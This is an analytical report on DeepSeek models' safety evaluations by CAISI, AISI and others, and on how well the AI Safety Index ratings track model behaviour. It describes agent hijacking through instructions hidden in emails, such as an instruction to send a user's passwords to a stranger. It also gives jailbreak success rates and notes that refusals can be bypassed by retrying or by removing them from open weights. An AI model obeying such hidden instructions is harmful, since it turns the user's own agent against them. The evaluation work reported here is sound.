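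According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also tested for *agent hijacking*. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, so it reads material that strangers wrote. CAISI describes hijacking as an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in that material. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the week's messages, and one message might contain an instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. CAISI counts an agent as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

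Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the leading American models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. Hijacking harms an innocent user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is trying to cause harm. The hijacking result therefore matters more than the 94% jailbreak result to a company that wants DeepSeek to handle its email.

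NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model in both tests, so V3.1, released almost three months later, was evidently no more secure. This suggests that DeepSeek had not met the Future of Life Institute's July request to fix R1's weakness to jailbreaks before the next release.

CAISI is not neutral, and it might choose tests on which Chinese models do badly. A White House plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said its findings showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But its jailbreak result agrees with Cisco's, and the Center for AI Safety's results also show that R1 is easy to attack as an agent. Another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did quite well in CAISI's tests the following summer, which suggests that the agency does not set out to make Chinese models look bad.

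### Tests of V4 in 2026

CAISI evaluated V4-Pro soon after its release in April 2026 and reported only on its capability and cost (CAISI, 2026). It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. It estimated that V4-Pro could solve 32% of a set of hard hacking exercises, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. These scores give some indication of how much harm the model could do, but not of how readily it would agree to help.

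Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, published a test of that willingness in May. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that V4-Pro refused 100% of direct harmful requests through DeepSeek's official API, but that the researchers' attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. They published no results for other companies' models alongside these, so the test can't rank DeepSeek against them. The results fit with the rise on AIR-Bench, since DeepSeek has made its model much better at refusing open requests, and with the still mediocre HarmBench score.

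The kind of question probably explains why the refusal rate was perfect here, while the Center for AI Safety found that V4-Pro refused no hazardous virology questions. Questions about why a virology experiment isn't working have legitimate uses, so a model has to recognise the danger in the subject itself. A model that has learned mainly to react to openly harmful requests will miss it.

V4-Pro appeared again in July 2026 as a comparison model in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI gave agents tasks involving email, calendars and documents, and attacked each model with whichever of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked best against it in trials. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also had an automated system develop new attacks, which GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than V4-Pro and the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.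 V4-Pro was therefore probably still well behind the American models in resisting hijacking.

CAISI found a similar order on sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered many more of them than the American models did, and the other Chinese models, including DeepSeek's V4-Pro, answered even more. CAISI measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answer was right, so a high rate doesn't prove that the model could help someone make a weapon.

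The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested V4-Pro's hacking skills that summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model. AISI estimated that a long attempt at such an attack cost $1.19 with V4-Pro at DeepSeek's prices, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.5.

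V4-Pro occasionally refused the short tasks, but AISI got past these refusals with a few more attempts. AISI was testing the model's skill and trying to get its best performance, so the result does not measure how V4-Pro treats ordinary users. It does suggest that the model's refusals would not slow a patient attacker much.

The two governments have in effect run some of the cyber evaluations that the Future of Life Institute could not find in DeepSeek's documents, but only after the weights were public.

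The Index skipped V3.2, so its benchmark scores leave out more than a year of DeepSeek's development.

### Testing a model and testing a service

DeepSeek's app and API can add protections that a downloaded copy lacks, so a test result depends on which of the three the testers used.

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 harmful requests, and a filter on the company's servers catches 30 of those 40 answers. A researcher who tests the downloaded model will correctly report a 40% failure rate, and one who tests the filtered service will correctly report 10%. A business that plans to run the model on its own computers needs the first figure, while a parent whose child uses the app needs the second.

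| Test | DeepSeek models | What the testers used |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Downloaded weights |
| Struppek and colleagues, May 2026 | V4-Pro | DeepSeek's API |
| CAISI, July 2026 | V4-Pro | Downloaded weights, no added filters |
| AISI, July 2026 | V4-Pro | A service other than DeepSeek's own |

Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI used downloaded weights for its 2025 evaluation. CAISI warns that, for its 2026 comparison, tests through DeepSeek's API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

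In 2026 CAISI tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, with the same filters that the public gets, but tested V4-Pro without filters. Some of the gap between DeepSeek's model and the American ones may come from the filters rather than the models. CAISI had a sound reason for testing this way, because people who host V4-Pro themselves will usually run it without filters, and nobody outside OpenAI can run GPT-5.5 without OpenAI's consent. However, the result doesn't show how safe DeepSeek's own app is.

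DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that R1 was safer with the risk control system in the company's service than on its own, and its tests suggest that the difference could be large. None of the outside tests in the table covered the consumer app, so they can't be used to check that claim.

The published failure rates are probably too low for downloaded models. CAISI tested the models with their trained refusals in place, but users can remove those refusals from an open-weight model, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse one.

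Of the tests in the table, only Struppek and colleagues' went through DeepSeek's own servers. Its attacks almost always succeeded, which shows that the API added little protection against determined attackers in May 2026. DeepSeek began offering API customers an optional safety filter that November, so developers who turn it on today may get better results.

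## Whether practice ratings track model behaviour

In July 2025, the companies with the best-rated safety practices also made the models that refused harmful requests most often. The match was loose and mostly reflected the gap between three leading companies and the rest, so it is little help in judging whether DeepSeek's models behave worse than those of xAI or Alibaba. DeepSeek's grade rose while its test results stayed the same, then fell while its models got better at refusing harmful requests.

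### Taking the tests out of the grade

Comparing the AI Safety Index with test results is partly circular, because the index's Current Harms domain includes some of those results. In July 2025, five of the domain's eight indicators were tests of models, and DeepSeek got 0.85 of its 2.20 points in that domain. The panel's Current Harms scores ranked the six companies with an AIR-Bench result in the same order as their refusal rates on that test, except that DeepSeek and xAI swapped places.

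A fair comparison has to leave out Current Harms. The table shows each developer's average across the other five domains, based on the Future of Life Institute's published scores, next to its AIR-Bench results.

| Company | Average of five domains | Rank for practices | AIR-Bench | Rank on AIR-Bench | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.61 | 1 | 0.82 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 1.91 | 2 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
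| Google DeepMind | 1.61 | 3 | 0.74 | 3 | 0 |
| xAI | 1.18 | 4 | 0.51 | 6 | 4 |
| Meta | 0.94 | 5 | 0.69 | 4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.27 | 6 | 0.53 | 5 | 1 |

Z.ai averaged 0.54 but had no AIR-Bench result. Leaving out Current Harms lowers DeepSeek's average from 0.37 to 0.27 but doesn't change the order of the seven companies, so circularity did not affect the ranking that July.

The practice ratings may still partly reflect model behaviour, because the reviewers received the evidence for every domain. A reviewer who had just read that Cisco got past R1's refusals on every prompt might have graded DeepSeek's risk assessment more harshly. The problem grew in later editions. In July 2025, the written standard for Risk Assessment covered only how likely a company was to detect dangerous capabilities. By December, the Future of Life Institute had added wording on how well serious harms were controlled,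 which depends partly on the model. The July 2025 scores therefore give the cleanest comparison.

### How closely the rankings agree

A *rank correlation* measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it, take each company's difference in rank, square it and add up the squares. For *n* companies without ties, the formula is:

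1 - (6 × sum of squares) ÷ (n × (n² - 1))

The squares in the table add up to 8, so for practices and AIR-Bench the result is:

1 - (6 × 8) ÷ (6 × 35) = 1 - 48 ÷ 210 ≈ 0.77

With only six companies, even a correlation this high could be due to chance. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would still occur about one time in ten. Statisticians usually look for a probability below one in twenty, which requires a correlation of about 0.89 with six companies.

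The next table repeats the calculation for the other benchmarks and editions, with the number of companies in brackets. Tied companies share a rank. The correlations were calculated for this report from the institute's published scores and are not findings of the institute or its panel.

| Benchmark | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 0.77 (6) | 0.50 (8) | 0.29 (8) |
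| HELM Safety | 0.72 (6) | 0.72 (6) | 0.72 (8) |
| TrustLLM | 0.06 (7) | 0.33 (8) | 0.59 (8) |
| Center for AI Safety set | Not used | 0.62 (8) | 0.83 (8) |

All eleven correlations are positive, which is some evidence of a real link, but weaker evidence than eleven independent results would be, because they all use the same companies and some of the same models. Only the Center for AI Safety's 0.83 is above the usual threshold for statistical significance, about 0.74 with eight companies, and one significant result out of eleven isn't strong evidence.

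The 2026 figures are also rougher than the others, because the Future of Life Institute published only letter grades for the domains that year. These grades don't show how xAI, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai rank against each other, or how DeepSeek ranks against Mistral. Depending on the true order, the correlation with AIR-Bench could be from about 0.25 to 0.59, and the correlation with the Center for AI Safety's set from 0.74 to 0.86.

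Another weakness of the method is that rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between scores. In July 2025, the TrustLLM scores were so close together that a hundredth of a point could move a company two places. A rank correlation treats such a gap like the one between OpenAI's 0.85 and xAI's 0.51 on AIR-Bench. The correlation of 0.06 between practice ratings and TrustLLM scores is therefore weak evidence that practices have nothing to do with behaviour.

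The July 2025 edition also included a contest on the Gray Swan Arena, a platform where people compete to make AI agents misbehave. Attackers succeeded in 1.45% of their chats with Anthropic's model, 2.46% with OpenAI's, 4.14% with xAI's and 5.90% with Meta's. The panel ranked the four companies' practices in the same order. But the contest didn't cover DeepSeek, and two unrelated rankings of four companies would match perfectly by chance one time in 24.

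### Where the agreement comes from

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the top three for practices in all three editions. In July 2025 they were also the top three on AIR-Bench, which accounts for most of the 0.77. Among xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, the practice rankings did not closely match the benchmark rankings.

Among the five lower-rated companies in December 2025, the correlation between practice ratings and AIR-Bench scores was -0.56, so companies with better ratings tended to do worse on the test. Among the five lower-rated companies with results in July 2026, it was about 0.2. With so few companies, neither figure means much alone, but they give no reason to trust the ratings as a guide to model behaviour within the lower group, where DeepSeek has always been.

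xAI is the clearest exception in 2025. Its average for practices that July was more than four times DeepSeek's, yet the two companies' models were almost level on AIR-Bench. Without xAI, the correlation rises from 0.77 to 0.90. xAI then finished its safety framework in August, and its average rose to 1.30 in December. Its new model, Grok 4, refused only 40% of AIR-Bench's requests, fewer than R1 did. The framework was about severe risks, so it needn't have improved everyday refusals, but a reader who took xAI's higher rating as a sign of a better-behaved chatbot would have been wrong.

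Alibaba Cloud makes an even neater comparison with DeepSeek. In December 2025 the two companies had exactly the same average across the five domains, 0.886. Alibaba's model refused 79% of AIR-Bench's requests, compared with 48% for DeepSeek's. On the Center for AI Safety's set, where lower is better, DeepSeek's 62.9 beat Alibaba's 71.3. Two companies with equal ratings for practices therefore came out in opposite orders on two safety tests. (The AIR-Bench result was for an open-weight Qwen3 model, while the other was for Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max.)

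In July 2026, reviewers called Alibaba's benchmark results "stronger than expected", and its model had the highest HELM Safety score of the eight tested. They still gave the company an F for Risk Assessment. These results are compatible because a model can refuse to help with a virus even if no one at the company has measured how much help it could give if it agreed.

### DeepSeek's grade and its test results over time

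DeepSeek's three grades allow a comparison within one company, which avoids some of the differences between firms. The AIR-Bench figures below are plain averages of the benchmark's four risk areas, to make all three editions comparable.

| Edition | Model tested | Average of five domains | AIR-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | R1 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| December 2025 | R1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
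| July 2026 | V4-Pro | About 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

DeepSeek's total score across all six domains rose by 3.90 points between July and December 2025, although the panel was still assessing R1. Its score rose by 1.74 in Information Sharing, 1.00 in Risk Assessment and 0.55 in Safety Frameworks, and fell by 0.21 in governance. Its Current Harms score rose by 0.82, even though R1's results on the benchmarks used in both editions had hardly changed.

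Two changes in the evidence could explain that 0.82. The Future of Life Institute dropped the Cisco test, on which DeepSeek's R1 had its worst result. In July its staff had also found no watermarking by DeepSeek, but reviewers later commended Chinese companies for watermarking their output, as national rules require.

The grade then fell in July 2026, when V4-Pro refused far more than R1 on both benchmarks in the table. Current Harms accounted for less than a third of the points DeepSeek lost.

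DeepSeek was not unusual. Seven companies had both a grade and an AIR-Bench result in each of the last two editions. Judging by their published totals and letters, all seven had lower averages for practices in July 2026 than in December, while five improved on AIR-Bench. For Z.ai, as for Alibaba, the December AIR-Bench result was not for the flagship model. The reviewers had some grounds for lower marks, such as the weakened pledges to pause. But two panellists had left and one had joined, and a drop across all seven companies may partly reflect stricter grading. A change in DeepSeek's grade is therefore poor evidence that its models have become safer or more dangerous.

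### Whether a rating predicts what comes next

A rating would be more useful if it predicted how a company's next model would behave. The Index offers a small test of this. All the models on the July 2026 benchmarks came out after the panel had finished its December 2025 grades, so the grades can't have been based on them. Eight companies were in both editions, but Meta had no benchmark results in 2026. For the other seven, with Current Harms left out, the December ratings correlate with the later results as follows:

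| July 2026 benchmark | Correlation with December 2025 practices |
|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 0.05 |
| TrustLLM | 0.28 |
| HELM Safety | 0.31 |
| Center for AI Safety set | 0.76 |

With seven companies, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant, so none of these is. Practice ratings from December barely predicted whose models would refuse most on AIR-Bench seven months later. Z.ai rose from sixth of the eight companies to first on that benchmark, and Google DeepMind dropped in rank as others improved. The companies' December AIR-Bench results predicted the later ones better, with a correlation of 0.51. On the Center for AI Safety's set, earlier results and earlier practice ratings predicted later results about equally well.

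Real incidents are a harder and perhaps more important test. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute began to record them under Current Harms. The reviewers cited lawsuits involving OpenAI and Google that alleged chatbots had contributed to self-harm and deaths. They gave xAI a failing grade in this domain, partly because of reports that Grok had generated child sexual abuse material. The institute's summary names no such incident for DeepSeek, but it would be naive to infer from this that poor practices go with fewer disasters.

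Counts of reported incidents don't give a fair comparison between DeepSeek and American developers. A chatbot with more users has more chances to be involved in a tragedy, and American families can take an American company to court. If someone misuses a copy of R1 on a private computer, DeepSeek may never hear of it, let alone the press. A fair comparison would need incidents per user and some way to count harm from downloaded models.

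Even a detailed safety framework may not help outsiders predict a company's decisions. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments made such predictions hard, and also made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. They acknowledge, as a limitation of their study, that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice.

They are more hopeful about the effect of ratings on companies, citing research that suggests companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But a company can respond to a bad rating by improving its documents, its models or both. If companies mostly improve their documents, publishing ratings could weaken the link between practices and model behaviour.

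### Why practices and behaviour might go together

Safety staff are the most obvious link between a company's practice ratings and its models' behaviour. A specialist who can design a test for biological risks can also find prompts that get past a model's refusals, and a company with the money to hire such specialists and run tests before release has a chance to fix the problems they find.

Wealth could also lead to both good practices and good behaviour, without the practices causing the behaviour. Rich companies can afford compliance staff, and they also tend to have more capable models, which may be better at recognising harmful requests. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety's set consists of tests on which models don't automatically improve as they get bigger. Practice ratings agree with results on that set about as well as with the others, or better, so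 model capability is probably not the whole explanation, though company wealth still could be.

Companies might also be trying to score well on both the practice ratings and the behaviour benchmarks. The benchmarks are public, and one reviewer warned that they are narrow and sometimes gamed. A company that cared mainly about its reputation could write a safety framework to satisfy the panel and train its model on refusal tests.

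### Why they might not

Writing and publishing a policy is easier than making a model hard to misuse. xAI raised its rating by publishing a draft framework and its system prompts, neither of which required any change to Grok. Conversely, DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused far more than R1 although the company still had no published framework.

Practices and refusal tests also address different dangers. AIR-Bench has thousands of requests on subjects such as defamation, privacy and surveillance, and a model gets the same credit for refusing each one. A safety framework mostly addresses a few catastrophic risks. If only one of a company's next ten models could help someone make a biological weapon, the framework would matter most for that model, because it might lead the company to delay the release. Refusal scores for the other nine would not show whether the company would do so.

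A good test result is also weaker evidence about the harm people could do with an open-weight model, such as those released by DeepSeek and Meta, than with a model that stays on a company's servers, because users can remove the refusals from a model they have downloaded.

Some of the disagreement may be noise, because the ratings and the test results were partly about different models. In 2026 the reviewers assessed xAI's risk testing on Grok 4.1 and Z.ai's on GLM 5, while the benchmarks covered Grok 4.3 and GLM 5.1. Such mismatches tend to weaken any correlation between ratings and results.

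### What DeepSeek's F tells a buyer, a regulator and a researcher

The ratings and most of the tests favour Anthropic over DeepSeek. DeepSeek's F is much less helpful to a buyer choosing between it and xAI, which also got an F in 2026. Their models were almost level on AIR-Bench that year, but xAI's did far better on HarmBench. The buyer should test the exact version they plan to use, with the same filters and on the same kinds of tasks. The F is also a reason for caution about later versions. DeepSeek has no published framework, and the Future of Life Institute found no public bug bounty, so a buyer is less likely to learn about a problem before it affects them.

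A regulator should treat the F as a reason to ask questions, not as proof that DeepSeek ran no tests. The panel could only note that DeepSeek hadn't published evaluations for biological weapons or cyberattacks, but a regulator may have the power to demand them. V4-Pro's better refusal scores aren't a substitute for those evaluations, because they don't show what the model can do once someone has removed its refusals.

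Researchers shouldn't use the overall letter grade as a measure of how safe a company's models are. The scores for separate domains are more informative, provided researchers leave out Current Harms and allow for changes in the panel and the grading standards. A better study would record ratings before each release, then run the same tests on every new model from many companies over several years. Researchers can start part of this work now with DeepSeek, because its public weights let them run the missing dangerous-capability evaluations themselves.
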